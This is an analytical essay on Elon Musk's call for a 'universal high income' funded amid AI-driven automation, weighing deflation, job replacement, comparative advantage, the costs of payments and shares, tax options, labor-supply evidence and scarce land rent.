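Musk expects rapid growth to push prices down. The American economy grew quickly from 1866 to 1914, but prices fell until 1897 and then rose. The main difference was the supply of gold, since the country was on the gold standard for most of this time. In the 1890s, new mines and a cheaper way of extracting gold from ore made the money supply grow faster. Rapid growth alone is therefore not enough to predict whether prices will rise or fall.

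The Fed has far more control over money than any government had under the gold standard. It aims for 2% inflation, mainly by adjusting an overnight interest rate, which was 3.75–4.00% in November. If AI started pushing prices down, the Fed would normally cut that rate so that people and companies borrowed more and banks created more money. If the rate reached zero, the Fed could create money and buy bonds with it.

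Musk has said that this won't be enough. In late 2025 he predicted deflation because "you simply won't be able to increase the money supply as fast" as output (Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is ‘1,000% going to go bankrupt’*). That is hard to reconcile with his later remark that creating money only takes a change in a database. Japan's experience supports his view better, because interest rates near zero and large bond purchases failed for years to produce much inflation there. Economists have long discussed handing new money directly to the public in such a case, which Milton Friedman illustrated with a helicopter dropping cash. Musk's checks are a reasonable last resort against deflation, but "MUST" is too strong.

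Paying for the checks with newly created money would also require the Fed's help, because the Treasury pays its bills from an account at the Fed that it can fill only with taxes and borrowing. Even if the Fed agreed, the payment that stops deflation could be much smaller or larger than the amount people need to live on. The real reason to send everyone money is that many people would have no wages, and that reason would hold even if prices were stable.

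The standard worry about deflation is that consumers delay purchases because things will be cheaper later, so companies lose sales and production slows. This is more convincing when prices fall because people have stopped spending, as they did in the early 1930s, than when prices fall because production has become cheaper. People have bought computers for decades knowing that next year's would be better value.

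Debtors have more to fear from falling prices. If prices and wages fall by 5% a year for ten years, the real cost of a fixed loan payment rises by about 67%. Falling prices made debts harder to repay for many American farmers before 1897, and their anger helped make the gold standard a central issue in the 1896 presidential election. In the future Musk predicts, a homeowner might lose the wage that paid the mortgage and still owe the bank the same number of dollars.

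The biggest debtor is the federal government. Musk expects AI and robots to solve its debt problem, but under the quantity equation, higher output alone would not do so. If output grew elevenfold while M and V stayed the same, prices would fall by 91% and total income in dollars would not change, so the ratio of debt to national income would stay the same too. If money also grew elevenfold, that ratio would fall to an eleventh of its former level. Musk's solution to the debt therefore depends on avoiding much of the deflation he predicts.

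### Will new jobs replace the old ones?

Sanjeev Sanyal, a former principal economic adviser to India's finance ministry, disputes the assumption behind this debate that AI will cause mass unemployment. He expects AI to disrupt work and then create new jobs, as earlier technologies did. Business Today reported that when a user on X asked him which jobs, he replied that nobody could forecast them, just as nobody in the late nineteenth century could have guessed the effects of electricity. He accuses Musk of assuming that the number of jobs and the range of things people want are finite. By that logic, he says, there should be no jobs or inflation today, because we already have more than the richest person in 1800 could have imagined.

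Sanyal is describing the lump-of-labor fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does is lost to people. But when a machine makes something cheaper, customers can spend the money they save on other things, which somebody has to produce. His point about inflation is weaker, because American prices fell between 1866 and 1897 even though people still wanted more.

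Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* adds that people have been giving work to machines for about 300 years, and the total number of jobs has kept rising. The libertarian magazine gives translation as a recent example. As AI made translation cheaper, customers bought more of it, and translators specialized in legal or medical texts, used AI to work faster, or left the profession. That evidence is from 2023, when AI translations needed much more checking than they do now.

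In the July interview, Musk said that "computer" was once a job title and that whole skyscrapers held people doing sums such as the interest on bank accounts. Hardly anyone would want that job back. He thinks the difference this time is speed. But speed alone would only make the transition more painful, and temporary support for the unemployed could deal with that. The case for a permanent universal income depends on a stronger claim, which Musk also makes, that AI and robots will do every job better than people, including the new ones. Pointing to the lump-of-labor fallacy doesn't refute this claim, because even if there is endless work to do, machines may do it.

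The better answer is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from dividing up work even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a robot can cook 20 meals or clean 10 rooms in an hour, while a person can cook 2 meals or clean 2 rooms. The robot gives up two meals for every room it cleans, while the person gives up only one. If the person spends an hour cleaning 2 rooms, the robot saves 12 minutes, in which it can cook 4 meals. That is twice what the person could have cooked in the hour, so there is still a reason to hire the person.

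This argument guarantees some work for people, but not a living wage. Nobody would pay the cleaner more for an hour's work than the price of the 12 minutes of robot time it saves. If a robot costs $20 an hour to run, the cleaner can earn at most $4 an hour. If mass production brings the robot's cost down to $1 an hour, the cleaner can earn at most 20 cents an hour, or about $32 for a month of full-time work. Meals would be cheaper too, so 20 cents might still buy lunch, but $32 would not cover the rent. Similarly, there was still work for horses after trucks and tractors arrived, but often not enough to pay for their feed.

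The argument from comparative advantage also depends on robot time being scarce. If another robot costs less than a person's food and housing, robot owners will build one instead of hiring someone. Musk expects "vast numbers of robots", and if he is right, he has a reply to this argument.

Reason also argues that people like dealing with people, a point that does not depend on what robots cost. Chess partly supports this. Musk told Beddoes that AI would become as unbeatable at everything as the program Stockfish is at chess, but Magnus Carlsen still has work because fans want to watch a human play. Very few people make a living from chess, though, while care, teaching and hospitality employ far more. How many of those jobs survive will depend on how much extra customers will pay for a human worker.

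Steve Hanke, a professor of applied economics at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that companies would replace most workers. He told Business Insider that replacing them would cost more than employing them, because AI needs so much power, water and equipment (TechSpot). His argument is stronger for robots than for software. It may be true of software in many jobs today, but it is a poor guide to the next decade if AI keeps getting cheaper as fast as Kording and Marinescu estimate.

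There was little sign of mass unemployment in 2026. The unemployment rate was 4.3% in April, and there were more than 67,000 openings for software engineers, the most in over three years, according to the Hoover Institution. As of June, the Yale Budget Lab still found no disruption that it could attribute to AI (Fortune (2026)). Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots* reported that employers blamed AI for more than 27,000 job cuts in the first quarter, 40% more than a year earlier. That is a small number compared with the more than 1.5 million people US employers lay off in an ordinary month. These figures are a good reason not to start sending checks for AI unemployment yet, but they are much weaker evidence about the 2030s.

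Widerquist thinks Musk has picked the wrong problem. He points out that unemployment is no higher than it was in the 1960s, despite half a century of automation, while low pay, inequality and insecurity have got worse. He overstates how little most Americans have gained, but his account fits the weakness in the comparative advantage argument, which is that machines can leave almost everyone with a job and still hold down what many of those jobs pay.

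## Since June 2026: who would own the machines, who would pay and what stays scarce

On 20 June 2026, Musk joined a debate about whether the US government should own stakes in AI companies. Vice President JD Vance and Senator Bernie Sanders had both taken part, and Sanders had a bill for a public fund that would hold AI shares. Musk preferred direct payments, writing on X, "Better just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury." Mullick (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* that he gave no policy framework, funding mechanism or timeline.

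### A check or a share

Congress sets the size of a government check and can cut it in the next budget. A share is property that gives its owner a claim on the company's profits and usually a vote. If robots make the company richer, that claim grows without any new law. A public fund like the one Sanders wants falls in between, because the public owns the shares but politicians still decide what to pay out. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed investment fund since 1982, and in 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half to help close a budget gap.

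By October, Musk had come to favour giving people shares. When Anthropic announced a fund that would hold 5% of its equity for public benefit, potentially worth $100 billion or more, Musk responded, "I recommend giving the shares directly to the public". On 19 October he pledged one of his own SpaceX shares to "every kid in America" in 2027, as "the first of many" (Berkowitz (2026), in *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America*). SpaceX now owns xAI, so each child would get a tiny stake in an AI company. MATR's *Elon Musk Giving Out SpaceX Shares As ‘Universal Basic Income’* (2026) calls the pledge a step toward "universal basic capital", the idea of giving everyone a stake in the machines, which has supporters in both parties. Whether he is proposing money or shares, Musk wants individuals to receive them directly, without a government or a fund holding them on their behalf.

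The gift would be worth nearly $11 billion, or about 1.2% of Musk's $908.5 billion fortune, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk vows to give a share of SpaceX stock* (2026). Each child would get about $146 in stock. A common rule of thumb for making an investment last is to spend 4% of it each year, which in this case is less than $6. At that rate, an income of $60,000 a year would require $1.5 million in shares, or more than 10,000 SpaceX shares per person. If Musk gave away everything he owns, each American would get a one-time payment of about $2,700.

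It also matters whether the children can sell their stakes, which Musk has not said. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) argues that universal basic capital reduces inequality only if people cannot sell or accumulate their stakes. Poor families would have the most reason to sell early. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and a small group of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry.

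### What a high income would cost

Musk has never named an amount, so this example assumes $60,000 a year for each of 340 million people. The payments would total $20.4 trillion a year, about two thirds of what the US economy produced in 2025 (about $31 trillion) and nearly four times what the federal government collected that fiscal year (about $5.2 trillion). Sanyal, the Indian economist who expects AI to create new jobs, wrote that Musk's plan "will bankrupt any government that attempts it" (quoted in eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes 'Universal High Income' to Combat Rising AI Unemployment*), which is about right for a $60,000 payment in today's economy.

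Gross cost overstates the burden, though, because many people would pay much of their check back in tax. For example, five people with an average income of $91,000, roughly US output per person, could fund the checks with a flat tax of 66%.

| Income | Tax | Check | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $60,000 | +$60,000 |
| $20,000 | $13,200 | $60,000 | +$46,800 |
| $50,000 | $33,000 | $60,000 | +$27,000 |
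| $100,000 | $65,900 | $60,000 | −$5,900 |
| $285,000 | $187,900 | $60,000 | −$127,900 |

The checks have a gross cost of $300,000, or 66% of the group's income, but only about $134,000, or 29%, moves from one person to another. This net cost is the better measure of how much the scheme redistributes. It is a poor guide to incentives, because all five people still lose 66 cents of every extra dollar they earn, on top of existing taxes.

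The net cost of a small UBI is also far below its gross cost. In 2017, Widerquist calculated that $12,000 per adult and $6,000 per child would cost $3.4 trillion gross but only $539 billion net. In newer work with the economist Jack Rossbach, he estimates that a UBI just large enough to end official poverty would cost 2.67% of GDP, or around $830 billion, down from more than 9% of GDP half a century ago. Widerquist says that 9% of GDP would now buy "a pretty high UBI". He wants people in the top 1, 10 or 20% to pay more tax for it because he thinks they have received most of the gains from growth, and he criticizes Musk for leaving them out.

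The cost fell because the poverty line buys about the same amount as it did 50 years ago, while the economy has grown several times over. This supports Musk's argument. If output rose tenfold and prices stayed the same, $60,000 for everyone would cost 6.6% of GDP, much less than rich countries already spend on pensions, health care and welfare. But the growth he predicts has to happen first, and someone still has to collect the 6.6%.

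### Which taxes would still work?

In the economy that Growiec and colleagues model, production needs physical capital, such as robots and computer chips, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. At first AI is a tool, so human thinking is scarce and earns a good wage. Once AI can do every essential task on its own, thinking is no longer scarce, because the software can run on every available machine. The number of machines then limits output, which is the same physical bottleneck that Kording and Marinescu describe. Because scarce inputs earn the most, physical capital's share of income rises toward 100%, and the shares of labor and AI software fall toward zero.

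This matters for taxes because taxing something that earns almost nothing raises almost no revenue. The paper compares six ways of sharing the gains.

| Method | What the government does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | gives everyone an equal stake in companies | fails if people can sell their stakes |
| Capital tax | taxes income from machines and pays it out | owners can move capital abroad |
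| Permits | auctions the right to build robots and chips | countries have to agree on limits and enforce them |
| Land or energy tax | taxes inputs that AI and robots need | natural resources earn less than 5% of income |
| Consumption tax | taxes what people buy | takes a larger share of poor people's income |
| Token tax | taxes the use of AI models | revenue fades as AI software gets plentiful |

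Growiec and colleagues favor universal basic capital, or a UBI that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income. In theory, a 100% capital tax would give everyone the same income as owning an equal share of every machine, an arrangement similar to the one in the Culture novels Musk likes. In practice, the owners would still run the companies and have a strong incentive to hide profits and lobby for smaller payments. Universal basic capital avoids some of this because the public's income grows along with everyone else's.

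The US is already very unequal. On the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone has the same amount and 1 means that one person has everything, US income before redistribution is 0.42, wealth is 0.75 and ownership of public stock is more than 0.9. If wages disappear, income will be distributed much more like stock ownership is now.

The model describes where the economy ends up but not when, so its ranking is less useful for the next ten years. A token tax is the weakest option in the long run but could work well early on, when a few companies earn most of the income from AI. Korinek and his fellow economist Lee Lockwood similarly favor consumption taxes while wages are shrinking, but expect them to fail later if AI systems use much of the output for purposes other than human consumption, such as building more machines.

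Other AI executives are more specific than Musk about the money. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested paying for a UBI by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. OpenAI's Sam Altman no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough, and prefers public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give people a share of computing power (Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). The taxes that last longest in the model are those on robots and chips, both of which Musk plans to make.

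### Would people quit too early?

Until machines can do nearly everything, the checks depend on people continuing to work. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped to fund, has produced the best American evidence on whether they would. It recruited 3,000 people in Texas and Illinois who were aged 21 to 40 and had low household incomes. It randomly chose 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, while the other 2,000 received $50 a month.

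Eva Vivalt and her colleagues found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that people who got the $1,000 payments were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labor force than the control group and worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours less a week. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much. Excluding the payments, recipients' own income was about $1,500 a year lower than the control group's. Most of the freed time went to leisure, and the researchers found no improvement in job quality.

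That is a moderate effect, about 13 cents of lost income for each extra dollar received. At the same rate, a $60,000 annual check would lower a person's earnings by almost $8,000 a year. The real drop would probably be larger. People in the trial knew the money would stop after three years, so they had good reason not to quit their careers, and their taxes didn't rise to pay for it. A cashier who received $60,000 a year for life and faced a 66% tax on wages might reasonably stop working.

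During the transition this would be a serious problem, because fewer workers would mean less output and less tax revenue just when the payments started. It would matter much less in the world Musk predicts, where robots do all the work and people work only if they want to. The trial is therefore another reason, besides inflation, to start with small checks.

### Not everyone can have a penthouse

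In April, Musk said that everyone could have a penthouse. The news site Semafor mocked the remark and argued that people will always invent new things to value. A simpler difficulty is that a building has only one top floor. Robots could build everyone an apartment as large and well equipped as a penthouse, but they couldn't give everyone a view over the same park. Cities cause some of this scarcity by limiting the number of towers, but each new tower blocks somebody's view.

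Owners of well-placed land earn a scarcity rent, which is income from owning something whose supply cannot expand. Cheap manufactured goods might raise this rent, because people who spend less on furniture and cars have more money to bid for a good location. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works out when this happens. In his model, people buy an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and everything else. The result is

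R = k(M − E)

where R is total rent, M is total income before counting rent, E is total spending on the automated good, and k is how much people spend on land for every dollar they spend on everything else. Rent goes up only if E goes down. So a lower price is not enough, because people may respond by buying far more.

Suppose M is 100, k is one half, and robots cut the price of manufactured goods by 90%. (These numbers are for illustration and are not Song's.)

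| Amount of goods people buy | Spending on goods | Total rent |
|---|---|---|
| before the price falls | 40 | 30 |
| twice as much | 8 | 46 |
| ten times as much | 40 | 30 |
| fifteen times as much | 60 | 20 |

Rent rises by more than half if people buy only twice as many goods, stays the same if they buy ten times as many, and falls if they buy even more. History suggests that the first case is the most realistic, at least for basics. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American families spent 57% of their budgets on food and clothing in 1901 and only 17% a century later, although they ate and dressed better. The share for housing rose from 23% to 33%, but part of that increase paid for bigger and better homes rather than rent on land.

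Higher rent does not have to make tenants poorer. If everyone saves about the same amount on goods and spends the savings bidding for land, each person gets as much land as before and has more of everything else. But someone who loses a wage while the neighbors keep theirs will be outbid. In the example, a person who owns no land but has an average income from other sources can afford only two thirds of an average share of land. Equal checks would therefore not give people equal access to whatever stays scarce. A land tax would help because it could return some of the rent to everyone, and owners cannot avoid it by moving their land abroad.

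### Will the owners share?

Hertz thinks AI's owners will not give up shares voluntarily. In Arab News, she argues that once wealth is locked in, its owners "rarely volunteer to dilute themselves", and compares the hope that they will to asking Victorian mill owners to invent the welfare state. Marinescu told Fortune (2026) that she worries AI's winners will ask, "why do we have to pay for all these people's problems?" Musk and Anthropic partly answered these concerns in October by voluntarily pledging shares. But Musk offered about 1% of his wealth and Anthropic 5% of its equity, and neither gave up control.

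Governments, rather than mill owners, built the welfare state. Germany introduced health insurance for workers in 1883, and Britain did so in 1911. This precedent is imperfect because those governments needed workers and soldiers, and workers could strike. People whose labor nobody needs would gain nothing by striking, but in a democracy they could still vote. Musk's prediction depends heavily on whether votes alone would be enough to secure them a high income.

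Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, states the same condition explicitly. He agreed in July that money won't matter in 2036, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*). In a 2024 essay he warned that a small elite could thrive while everyone else faced economic instability, and he proposed a UBI to prevent it. Khosla has as much to gain from AI as Musk does and is about as optimistic about it, so his doubts are hard to dismiss as hostility to Musk or to AI.

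The problem is worse in countries that lose jobs to AI but have no AI companies to tax, and Hertz asks who will support people there. Musk's checks would come from the US Treasury, and the US government has no obvious reason to send them to people in Kenya, for example. Paying everyone on Earth $60,000 a year would cost about $490 trillion annually, more than four times what the world produces. Hertz suggests an International AI Dividend Fund, which would put a modest levy on the profits or computing use of the largest AI and cloud companies and pay the countries that automation hurts most. She admits that this would be politically hard. It may be even harder than she suggests, since rich countries have mostly failed to meet their old target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

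Musk could give a better reply than he has. As output grows, a lower tax rate can fund the same payments, and owners who would fight a 66% tax might tolerate one of 6.6%, especially if the alternative is unrest. Even before tax, owners may not keep most of the gains. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators had captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers through lower prices. If several companies sell good robots, competition should push prices down again, including in countries that make no robots.

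This reply is strong for manufactured goods, since even a modest tax could let everyone live in material comfort, but it is weaker for whatever stays scarce. In an economy ten times as large, average output per person would be about $910,000, and somebody living on $60,000 would have a fifteenth of that. That person could own plenty of goods and still be unable to buy a home in a popular neighborhood. For recipients to keep up, the checks would have to grow with the economy, and they would then cost two thirds of GDP again.

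### "Jobs are going to change"

On 29 September, after President Trump's lunch with technology executives, Musk told reporters outside the West Wing that the most likely outcome was an "age of abundance" with a universal high income. He said robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world "better medical care than anyone here, including me". A reporter objected, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk replied, "Well, jobs are going to change. Jobs have always changed" (Stanciuc (2026), in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*).

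The reporter had a point, because about half of Americans get their health insurance through an employer. The United States spends $14,775 per person on health care, almost twice the average in comparable countries, yet about 26.7 million people had no insurance throughout the previous year. Even a country with some of the world's best hospitals can leave people unable to pay for treatment. Robot doctors would make treatment cheaper, but patients without a wage would still need some way to pay.

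Musk's answer that jobs have always changed is also hard to reconcile with his prediction that work will be optional in 10 to 20 years. He supported it with the example of human computers, which he had given The Economist in July. Sanyal and other critics use the same argument against him.

In *Elon Musk*, Hilotin interprets the remarks as describing the transition, when demand for human labor could stay strong. Musk may have meant this, and it would be consistent with work becoming optional later. But it would weaken his case for sending checks soon, since he proposed them as a remedy for unemployment. If he instead expects jobs to disappear, telling an unemployed patient that jobs have always changed doesn't address the problem.
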